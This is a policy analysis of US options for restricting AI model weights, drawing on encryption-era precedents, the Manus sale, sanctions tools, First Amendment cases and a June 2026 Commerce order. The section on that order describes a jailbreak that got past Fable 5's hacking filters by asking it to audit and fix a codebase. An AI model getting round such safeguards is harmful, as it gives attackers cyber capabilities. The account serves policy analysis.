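Training abroad is simpler because staff can run a rented cluster over the internet without moving. Finding 32,000 available H100s for a run of 10^26 operations may be harder than paying for them. Since the weights are created abroad, nobody has to send them out of the United States. A provision in the diffusion rule addressed weights trained abroad, including versions that someone later fine-tuned or compressed, but BIS has since deleted it. Sending training code from California to a cluster in Norway is still an export, though it usually needs no licence.

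Publishing weights from another country takes very little time or money. At one byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 would take less than 40 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. But a US company that sends finished weights to its own subsidiary in Singapore exports them before anyone publishes them.

The diffusion rule's AIA exception would often have let a company transfer weights to a subsidiary without applying for a licence. This was harmless because the rule did not restrict publication. If a rule did restrict publication, the same exception would let the subsidiary receive the weights lawfully and then post them online, unless the government made secrecy a condition of the transfer.

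| What moves | Main cost | Time needed | US law that could still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and staff | Persuading researchers to emigrate, replacing investors and computing power | Months or years | Controls on any weights and know-how they take along |
| Training run | Chip time, about $120 million for 10^26 operations | About three months once a cluster is free | Controls on the chips and on help from the United States |
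| Publication | Almost nothing | Hours | Controls on sending the file abroad |

### Encryption in the 1990s

Critics most often cite the US encryption controls as a precedent. For years American companies could generally export encryption only with keys of up to 40 bits, which an attacker could break by trying every possible key. Foreign companies sold stronger products and advertised that American rules did not apply to them.

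*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. An earlier survey had found 656 products in 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption, and the average quality was about the same as that of American products.

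These figures are good evidence that the controls did not stop people abroad from getting strong encryption, but weaker evidence that they caused the foreign growth, because the internet was expanding quickly and demand for encryption would have grown anyway. The survey counted products rather than sales and updated only the foreign part of its database, so it does not show whether foreign companies were gaining on American ones, which had made 963 of the 1,619 products known in 1997. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research.

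Much of the foreign encryption industry had started outside the United States. The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported versions of the Netscape or Microsoft browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a US advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the expertise already existed in many countries, so the technology was not "slipping away" from the United States. Foreign teams had submitted 10 of the 15 candidates for the US government's next encryption standard.

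Some American companies shifted work abroad. Hoffman and colleagues report that PGP, RSA and Sun bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so that they could ship products from countries with looser controls. RSA's move is the best documented. In January 1999 the Californian company announced a subsidiary in Brisbane that would sell encryption with keys of any length. American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley* reports that the deal took months of negotiation with the Commerce Department. Jim Bidzos, RSA's president, said moving production offshore was the only way to compete with foreign rivals such as Baltimore Technologies, according to Tech Monitor.

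Bellovin (1999), relaying a Wall Street Journal report in *RSA's Australian deal*, wrote that the Commerce Department allowed no US technology or personnel to be involved in making the product. RSA met this condition by hiring two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, and building the product on SSLeay, a free encryption program they had already written. Broiles (1999), in *Re: RSA's Australian deal*, thought that Sun and C2Net had used the same approach before. In *RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy*, WilmerHale, the law firm that advised RSA, describes the subsidiary as a joint effort with the department. RSA complied with the controls while keeping its headquarters in California.

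The advantage did not last long, because the United States simplified its encryption rules on 14 January 2000, about a year after RSA's announcement, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Australia could also have closed the route. Bellovin noted that it might tighten its own controls because the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and related technology, had added provisions on encryption in December 1998.

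OpenBSD, a free operating system with strong encryption built in, didn't have to move because it was already based in Canada. The project explained on its website that the Canadian export list placed no significant restriction on encryption software and explicitly allowed the export of freely available programs. *Cryptography in OpenBSD* (Keromytis, 1999) adds that everyone who worked on the project's encryption did so outside countries with restrictive laws. A volunteer project could arrange this by choosing who wrote which part of the code.

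### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out, and anyone may design a chip that uses it. The foundation that oversees it was registered in the United States, and its foreign members worried that Washington might one day restrict their access. The foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that they were "concerned about possible geopolitical disruption", according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based chip tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*.

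The foundation, now called RISC-V International, first mentioned its plan to leave in December 2018 and incorporated in Switzerland in March 2020. It left because it feared a future rule. It says there had been no US export restrictions on RISC-V and that the move "does not circumvent any existing restrictions".

However, only the legal home of a small non-profit moved. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* names Nvidia, Google and Qualcomm among the companies that have adopted RISC-V designs, and none of them had to move to Switzerland to keep using the standard. A foundation that publishes other people's model weights could probably change countries just as easily. But weights trained in California would still be of US origin, and the developer would have to export them to the foundation before it could publish them.

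### Manus

Manus is the closest precedent in the AI industry, and it is discouraging for any company that hopes to escape its home government's control by moving abroad. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Manus launched in March 2025 and moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore that summer. It laid off staff in China as part of the move, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

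The law firm O'Melveny describes such moves as a way for Chinese technology companies to cope with conflicting Chinese and American restrictions. Manus's move seemed to work at first. Meta completed its purchase of the company for around $2 billion in late December 2025, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), but on 8 January China's commerce ministry said it would look into the deal. From March, Chinese authorities barred the two co-founders from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the companies to undo the sale.

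O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes the order to undo the deal as the first time China has used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed acquisition. The order was one sentence long and referred to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity. O'Melveny infers that Beijing disregarded the Singapore registration and focused on the Chinese business behind it, and advises buyers to assume any AI company with Chinese origins may remain within Beijing's reach.

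Meta complied, and by early June it had cut Manus off from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus told users that it was returning to independent operation. Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) reported in October that Manus had raised more than $500 million and was reopening its Beijing office.

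Beijing cancelled the sale but left the move to Singapore alone. It could cancel the sale because the founders were in China and Meta still controlled a company to hand back. Neither would have helped if Manus had instead published the weights of a powerful model from Singapore in the autumn of 2025, because an order the following April would have come months too late. A government that wants to control weights has to act before they leave the country. China does this with export controls, which DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared in October (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

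### What AI developers have done so far

No American developer has yet had to choose between publishing its weights and staying in the country, because the diffusion rule exempted published weights. The closest evidence is how AI companies have reacted to other rules.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI did not carry out the threat, even though leaving a market is much easier than moving a company.

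In 2024, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable, Meta withheld the versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images from the EU. Their licence excluded people and companies based there. Meta did not have to move any staff or computers. The exclusion protected Meta legally, but it could not keep copies out of Europe, because the files were public everywhere else.

Anthropic also stayed in the United States when the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 led it to switch off two models worldwide. The shutdown lasted 18 days, far too short for anyone to organise a move. Thorbecke (2026) argued in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that withdrawing the models still helped Chinese developers, who already had lower prices and could now also advertise greater reliability.

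AI companies have most clearly moved training abroad because of a rule, although the rule restricted chips rather than publication. Chinese developers rent American chips abroad that they cannot buy for use at home. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026, but the new US restrictions could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

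These accounts are anonymous, and one source also blamed the Z.ai delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Still, they suggest that training abroad has mattered a great deal to Chinese developers, and that this training depends on the country that controls the chips. Other customers can use the capacity that Chinese companies give up, and The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are already looking for American clients to replace those companies. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later.

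A company can also benefit from another country's rules through a subsidiary, without anyone emigrating. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they supply advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, while the parent companies remain in China (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*).

Liu (2026), in *The returnees*, reports that a growing number of AI researchers are going back to China, where DeepSeek's success has shown that they do not need an American employer to do important work. They take with them knowledge that no control on weights would cover. But this movement began without any limit on publication, so it is poor evidence of what such a limit would cause.

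### Which move is most plausible for weights

The encryption precedent does not apply well to frontier developers. RSA needed two cryptographers and a program they had already written. To repeat this with a frontier model, a company would have to find a foreign team able to train one without American help and pay for tens of thousands of chips. It could instead buy a foreign developer and let it work independently, but few developers outside the United States and China are close to the frontier, and Beijing has now blocked the sale of a much less important company.

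The OpenBSD precedent fits smaller projects much better. A group that fine-tunes published weights needs few people and a modest number of chips, and could organise itself in much the same way. Older capabilities will also become easier to move as training gets more efficient.

Moving abroad takes too long to be worthwhile for the sake of releasing one model. RSA's arrangement took months and RISC-V's move took 15 months, while foreign open models trail the best closed models by about two to eight months. By the time a US developer had settled abroad to publish a model, a Chinese company would probably have published something similar. Leaving makes more sense for a developer that expects to be barred from publishing for years. A government that only wants a delay of a few months therefore gives companies little reason to leave, especially if it commits to an end date.

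Publication is the most plausible of the three moves, because it is easy and some weights are already abroad. US companies keep copies of their models in foreign data centres to serve customers there, and an employee in Dublin with access to one could post it within hours. A disgruntled employee or a small developer with no American customers might take the legal risk.

An established company would find it much harder to do this lawfully. Weights trained in the United States remain of US origin even after they are moved to Dublin, so the company would also have to train the model abroad, perhaps with foreign staff, as RSA did. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which all release open models, have most of their management and much of their business in the United States. They would be risking both to publish a file that earns them nothing directly, so they would probably comply with a national limit,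 even though the weights could be sent abroad in under an hour.

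## How far one country's law reaches abroad

A US limit on publishing weights would not bind foreign developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. US law can still affect them, since many want American chips, money or customers. This gives the US government leverage over people and companies, but much less control over weights that people around the world have already copied.

### What each tool can do to a published model

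Kimi K3 is a good test case for whether the US government could stop people from using a foreign model, because its developer is based in Beijing and the weights are already public.

A foreign direct product rule legally binds anyone in the world who ships goods made with US technology or equipment, but in practice it binds companies that depend on American suppliers or customers, such as TSMC. It would be of little use against the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The diffusion rule's provision on weights trained abroad exempted published weights, and BIS has since deleted that provision. A new version without the exemption could require a student in Berlin to get a US licence before sending the file to a friend in Zurich. To enforce that requirement, BIS would have to prove which chips Moonshot had used and identify the student.

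Suppliers need a licence to send items covered by the EAR to a foreign company on the Entity List, but nobody needs one to download what the company gives away. BIS put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the list in January 2025. The listing may have made Z.ai's training slower or more expensive, but the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Americans are free to use both.

Financial sanctions bind Americans wherever they are and indirectly bind foreign banks that need access to dollars. The Treasury can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. Sanctions on Moonshot could affect Kimi K3 even after publication, because the model's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, which American hosts could then not sign. GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which requires no agreement or payment, so sanctions on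 Z.ai would be less of a problem for hosts.

It is uncertain whether US sanctions can stop people from using model weights that are free to download. The main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), has an exception for "informational materials" called the Berman Amendment, and nobody has established whether weights qualify. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction certain parts of Tornado Cash, a program for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, because they ran automatically and nobody could own or control them. Moonshot still has legal rights in its model Kimi K3, so a court might treat those weights differently.

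Conditions on hosting would bind model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that run open models for customers. These conditions could matter because Kimi K3 is too large for most people to run themselves, so most users depend on a host. At one byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, the weights would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which would cost about $1 million to buy. An attacker could instead rent the chips and load the weights privately for about $60 an hour, at the $1.75 per chip-hour implied by OpenAI's spending. A small customer would pay more, but probably not enough to deter a serious criminal group. Liability for hosting would stop many ordinary users but few determined attackers, unless cloud companies also had to inspect what their customers run.

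A procurement ban binds government agencies and, if it is broad enough, their contractors. Congress passed a broad one in 2018, barring agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei and ZTE equipment. Such a ban is relatively easy to enforce because the government controls its own spending, but it does not restrict anyone else. A ban on Chinese models would also raise the awkward question of whether it covers models built with Chinese help, such as Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling.

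| Tool | Whom it binds | Effect on Kimi K3's published weights | Effect on Moonshot's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct product rule | Anyone shipping goods made with US technology, mainly chipmakers | Almost none | Fewer chips for training |
| Entity List | Moonshot's suppliers | None | Fewer chips and other US supplies |
| Financial sanctions | Americans, and foreign banks that need dollars | Large American hosts could not sign the licence agreement | Less money and fewer customers |
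| Conditions on hosting | Sites and cloud companies within US reach | Fewer ordinary users | A smaller American market |
| Procurement ban | Agencies and perhaps their contractors | No use in government work | No government customers |

### The June 2026 order

The US government has acted much more forcefully against an American company. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two models it had released three days earlier, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. The company sold Fable to the public with filters that block dangerous requests about hacking. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

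The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one required a licence for access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market.

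The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way past Fable's filters. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and how the company had responded.

Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, giving the government's side. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control as a last resort after the company refused. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials also told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more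 advanced model's full hacking abilities. Several of the outlet's sources said the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of President Trump's new executive order on AI.

On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the jailbreak it knew of was narrow. In that jailbreak, a user asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor, known ones. Anthropic warned that recalling models on such grounds would stop almost all new releases across the industry. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

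Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

Neither side has published anything that settles whether Anthropic refused to act. Anthropic had a stake in the results of its own tests, but its technical case still looks stronger because it named models that other people can test. The government had not publicly explained its concern by 24 June, when The Next Web reported on the case. If Anthropic is right, the order removed an ability that users could still get from a Chinese company.

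### How the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also refused harmless programming requests more often. CAISI examined the old and new safeguards, and its researchers agreed, according to Anthropic, that both were extremely strong.

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, allowed selected organisations to use Mythos again. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes his letter of 30 June, which told Anthropic that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence. He cited the company's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.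 Fable became available again on 1 July.

Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Miami Herald. No federal statute requires a company to get a model approved before release. The government had in effect used an export control to gain a say over Anthropic's future releases, including those to American customers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the unpublished review framework that followed in August a de facto licensing system.

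The order also affected people who had no connection with the jailbreak. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban hampered legitimate defensive work, according to Baran. A company that could verify its users' nationality might keep serving Americans under a similar order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks.

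### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review essay on the case identifies two provisions that the department cited. The first, section 744.22 of the EAR, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the department applied its order to all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Britons, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits a new AI model better, but it does not establish that a customer receives an export by using the model.

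The rules on exports and deemed exports fit the weights themselves fairly well. But a customer who uses a model through a cloud service never receives the weights, and BIS has traditionally left cloud services outside the EAR.

The Commerce Department could argue that access to a model amounts to release because customers can distil it. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing. In 2016 BIS explained that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. The essay also compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Recovering a model's abilities from its answers is also laborious, so it would be odd to treat those answers more strictly than object code.

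Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the answers may themselves be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, which could include instructions for certain hacking tools. A customer who receives such an answer has clearly received the information, so this avoids the problem with "release". But the department named two whole models in its letter and did not mention particular answers. To justify blocking a Canadian lawyer's request to summarise a contract, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous requests from the rest, which the parties disputed.

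The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would largely remove the argument that a hosted service is not an export. The government would still have to make the model a controlled item, through either an entry on the control list or a letter to the developer. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power suggests that the agency needs clearer authority, because the rule requires licences for supplying the chips but not for renting them out.

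Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute either. IEEPA covers more kinds of transaction than the EAR, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services. But the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter, and an AI company could make an argument under the Berman Amendment that it could not make under the EAR.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on the published exclusion. That seems doubtful, because millions of people could use Fable but nobody could download it and pass it on.

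### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion Legaltech v. United States*). Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and its platform depended on Anthropic's models. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to set the order aside, and said it would also seek a temporary block on enforcement. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

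Legion argued that no classification on the control list covers access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also accused the government of exceeding both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. Legion also claimed that the models and their answers are informational materials. Legion had good reason to attack the government's authority directly, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies.

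The court never decided these questions because Legion dropped the suit after the government restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The outcome suited everyone in the short term but left the law as uncertain as before. The department can send another letter, and a company that receives one will again have only hours to decide whether to obey an order that may be unlawful. Few would risk criminal penalties by refusing.

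### If Fable's weights had been public

The order took effect quickly because Anthropic and a few American cloud companies controlled all lawful access to the models. The government only had to send one letter to one domestic company, without finding any users. Foreign customers lost access even though they were not subject to US law.

Suppose Anthropic had instead published Fable's weights on 9 June. At the rate gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded, three million times a month, people would have downloaded Fable about 300,000 times before the letter arrived. A model as large as Fable would probably attract fewer downloads, but one copy in another country would be enough for someone to post it again. Anthropic could have removed the original file, but it could not have disabled existing copies or added the improved filter to them.

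The legal argument would also have been different for published weights. The order rested on the claim that hosted access is an export, which is uncertain but arguable. The EAR excludes published weights, so the department would first have had to change that rule.

*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the reversal as evidence that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. This is plausible, and competition from other models must have made the shutdown more costly for Anthropic. But the government lifted the controls after obtaining a better filter and several promises, so it may have got what it wanted. The episode is strong evidence that Washington can stop a hosted American model, but we can infer little from it about how long the government could keep one off the market.

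### Proposals against Chinese open models

Three weeks after Anthropic restored Fable, US officials believed that Moonshot had distilled it to build Kimi K3, and Moonshot was about to release K3's weights publicly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American ...", according to the International Center for Law & Economics. He later said that sanctions were "on the table", according to a September Lawfare article, which also mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. MacCarthy's Tech Policy Press article says some officials suggested they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for the alleged distillation.

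These officials may have wanted to punish Moonshot or to keep its model away from users, and these aims require different tools. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List or sanctioning it would be a reasonable punishment for copying, because it would raise the cost of the company's next model. Neither would remove K3 from anyone's computer. Making companies liable for hosting K3 would reduce its use in the United States, but much of the cost would fall on American cloud companies and start-ups that had copied nothing.

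The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes restrictions, thinks the most plausible case against Chinese open weights is about trade. On this view, China is exporting aggressively, as it has in other industries, to undercut American producers. An import duty, the usual remedy for dumping, would not help because it is charged as a percentage of the price, and the weights are free to download.

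Executive Order 13873, which addresses foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American information technology, may be a better legal basis for restricting Chinese models. The Harvard Law Review essay considers it a poor basis for the order to Anthropic because it concerns imports, but Chinese models are imports. In 2024 BIS used this authority to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. People who already had the software could keep using it without penalty, but it soon became less useful without updates. A similar ban on an open model would be weaker, because a downloaded model keeps working just as well without updates.

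By early December 2026 the government had evidently not adopted a general ban on hosting Chinese open weights. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, an American company's site, in early November, and Americans could still download it. The government adopted the November rule on chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies. That rule does not affect models already public, but it could delay the next ones.

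### Khawam's argument about chokepoints

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, begins his September 2026 article with the June order. He argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only at "the right chokepoints".

A chokepoint is useful only if a few identifiable parties control something that others need and cannot easily get elsewhere. The June order met the first condition, since only Anthropic could provide Fable, but perhaps not the second, if other models could do the same things. Training is a chokepoint as long as developers need large numbers of American-designed chips, and hosting is one for ordinary users of very large models. The best chokepoint is the period between training and publication, because the developer still has the only copy of the weights, and no comparable chokepoint remains after publication. However,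 the US government can use that period only with developers under its jurisdiction.

A country could also control a model's answers. An article in Just Security from the Law Reform Institute argues that frontier models can probably already produce technical information that US law controls, whether or not anyone restricts their weights. It also acknowledges that the existing rules suit separate transfers between known parties better than a service that answers unlimited questions from anonymous users. A company that hosts a model can filter its answers, but nobody can do this for a person running Kimi K3 on rented chips, so this control depends on the same hosts as the other controls.

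One objection to Khawam's approach is that chokepoints become less effective as training gets more efficient and developers compress models to run on fewer chips. This is a serious problem for a permanent policy, but less so for one meant only to cause a delay.

Another objection is that using these points to hold back American models would mainly help Chinese ones. An August article in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models. A different Lawfare article rejects the broader assumption that the United States can capture most of the economic gains from AI by denying its best models to rivals. Both are good objections to banning all open models, but they are weaker against stopping one model with an unusual ability to help make biological weapons, because the government's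 purpose would be to prevent an attack rather than to win customers.

The United States also needs help from other governments to control chokepoints abroad. An American licence requirement does not oblige a French host to remove a model unless the host depends on American business. Countries normally coordinate such rules through multilateral export control agreements, but SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that how these agreements' standards apply to AI models is open to interpretation. Allies could therefore refuse to restrict weights without breaking any existing promise, and those that build their own services on open models would have good reason to do so.

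## Whether a government may license publication

The best time to restrict a model's weights is before the developer publishes them, but in the United States, a law that requires permission to publish may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The problem hardly arises for closed weights, because a developer that sends a file to a data centre in Abu Dhabi is delivering a product to a customer, and governments have licensed such deliveries for decades. Posting the file for everyone is publishing, as authors and scientists do, and export law has long exempted public information. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order argues that the exclusion for published information in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), like the exception for informational materials in sanctions law, incorporates First Amendment values into trade rules.

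BIS could amend the exclusion, but the change would still have to comply with the Constitution. A court would have to decide whether weights are speech and, if so, whether the government may require permission before anyone publishes them. The closest precedents concern encryption programs and files for printing guns.

### The encryption cases

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. Export rules required him to get permission, and the State Department refused it for both. Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled for him two to one.

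In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) treated the export rules as a system for licensing publication. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. She left open whether object code, the version that a machine runs, is also speech. According to the Internet Library summary of the case, the agency had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Fletcher also objected that officials could block speech indefinitely "with no clear criteria for review", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

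The ruling has no legal force. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case, and Chief Judge Hug withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government settled before the larger court could rule and let Bernstein post his work (Rozenshtein, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, 2024).

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a professor who wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech because programmers exchange ideas through it, as musicians do through a score. But because code also makes computers do things, the court applied only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and to burden speech no more than necessary.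 The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met this test.

A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit went further and accepted that even object code can be speech when one programmer uses it to communicate with another. But it still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did when run.

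### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing a working plastic pistol. In 2013 the State Department ordered the company to take them down, saying that posting them was an unlicensed export. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the licence requirement while the case continued, without ruling on whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018.

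*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts how the legal dispute continued after the settlement. In the same year as the settlement, New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state computer files that can program a printer to make a gun, unless the recipient is a licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026.

Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, agreed with earlier courts that code can be speech, but held that judges may not assume it is. The publisher must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent gets no First Amendment protection. She rejected the comparison with a musical score because playing music is always expressive, while a program can make a machine act without conveying anything to anyone.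 Containing information is also not enough for code to be protected. Other courts had already treated aeronautical charts as tools, closer to a compass than to a book.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files expressed. The trial judge had invited it to add the missing facts, but it declined. So the case did not settle whether gun files are speech, and the trial judge never reached the question of prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before publishing. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nonetheless describes the decision as improving technology companies' chances, because the panel confirmed that some code is protected.

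In August the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Defense Distributed (2026) contends that the federal appeals courts now disagree, and asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). By 2 December the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

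### Applying the cases to weights

| Case | Status | When code counts as speech | Likely result for a frontier model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Withdrawn | People read it and use it to express scientific ideas | Probably not speech, because nobody can read them |
| *Junger* (2000) | Binding in the Sixth Circuit | It is source code | Unclear, because weights are not source code |
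| *Corley* (2001) | Binding in the Second Circuit | It conveys information that a programmer can understand | Doubtful, and a limit aimed at what the model does might survive anyway |
| *Defense Distributed* (2026) | Binding in the Third Circuit; Supreme Court petition pending | The publisher proves an expressive use | Depends on why the developer publishes them |

The Third Circuit's test could treat two similar-looking releases differently. A researcher who posts a small model so that colleagues can check a claim about its internal workings is using the weights to make a scientific argument. A company that posts a frontier model so that businesses can run it would find it harder to say what idea the file communicates.

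Rozenshtein thinks weights are functional in nearly every case. He compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot say what the list of numbers means without running the model or analysing it by computer. People do not use such lists to talk to each other. He distinguishes weights from scientific data, which is also unreadable in raw form, because people mainly use weights to make a computer do something and seldom to describe the world.

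He allows two exceptions. First, a restriction might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because it comes as object code. He thinks this seldom matters because most people use hosted models. Ordinary users can do so, but a hospital that may not send patient records to an outside server cannot. Second, someone might release a model as a protest, for example against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

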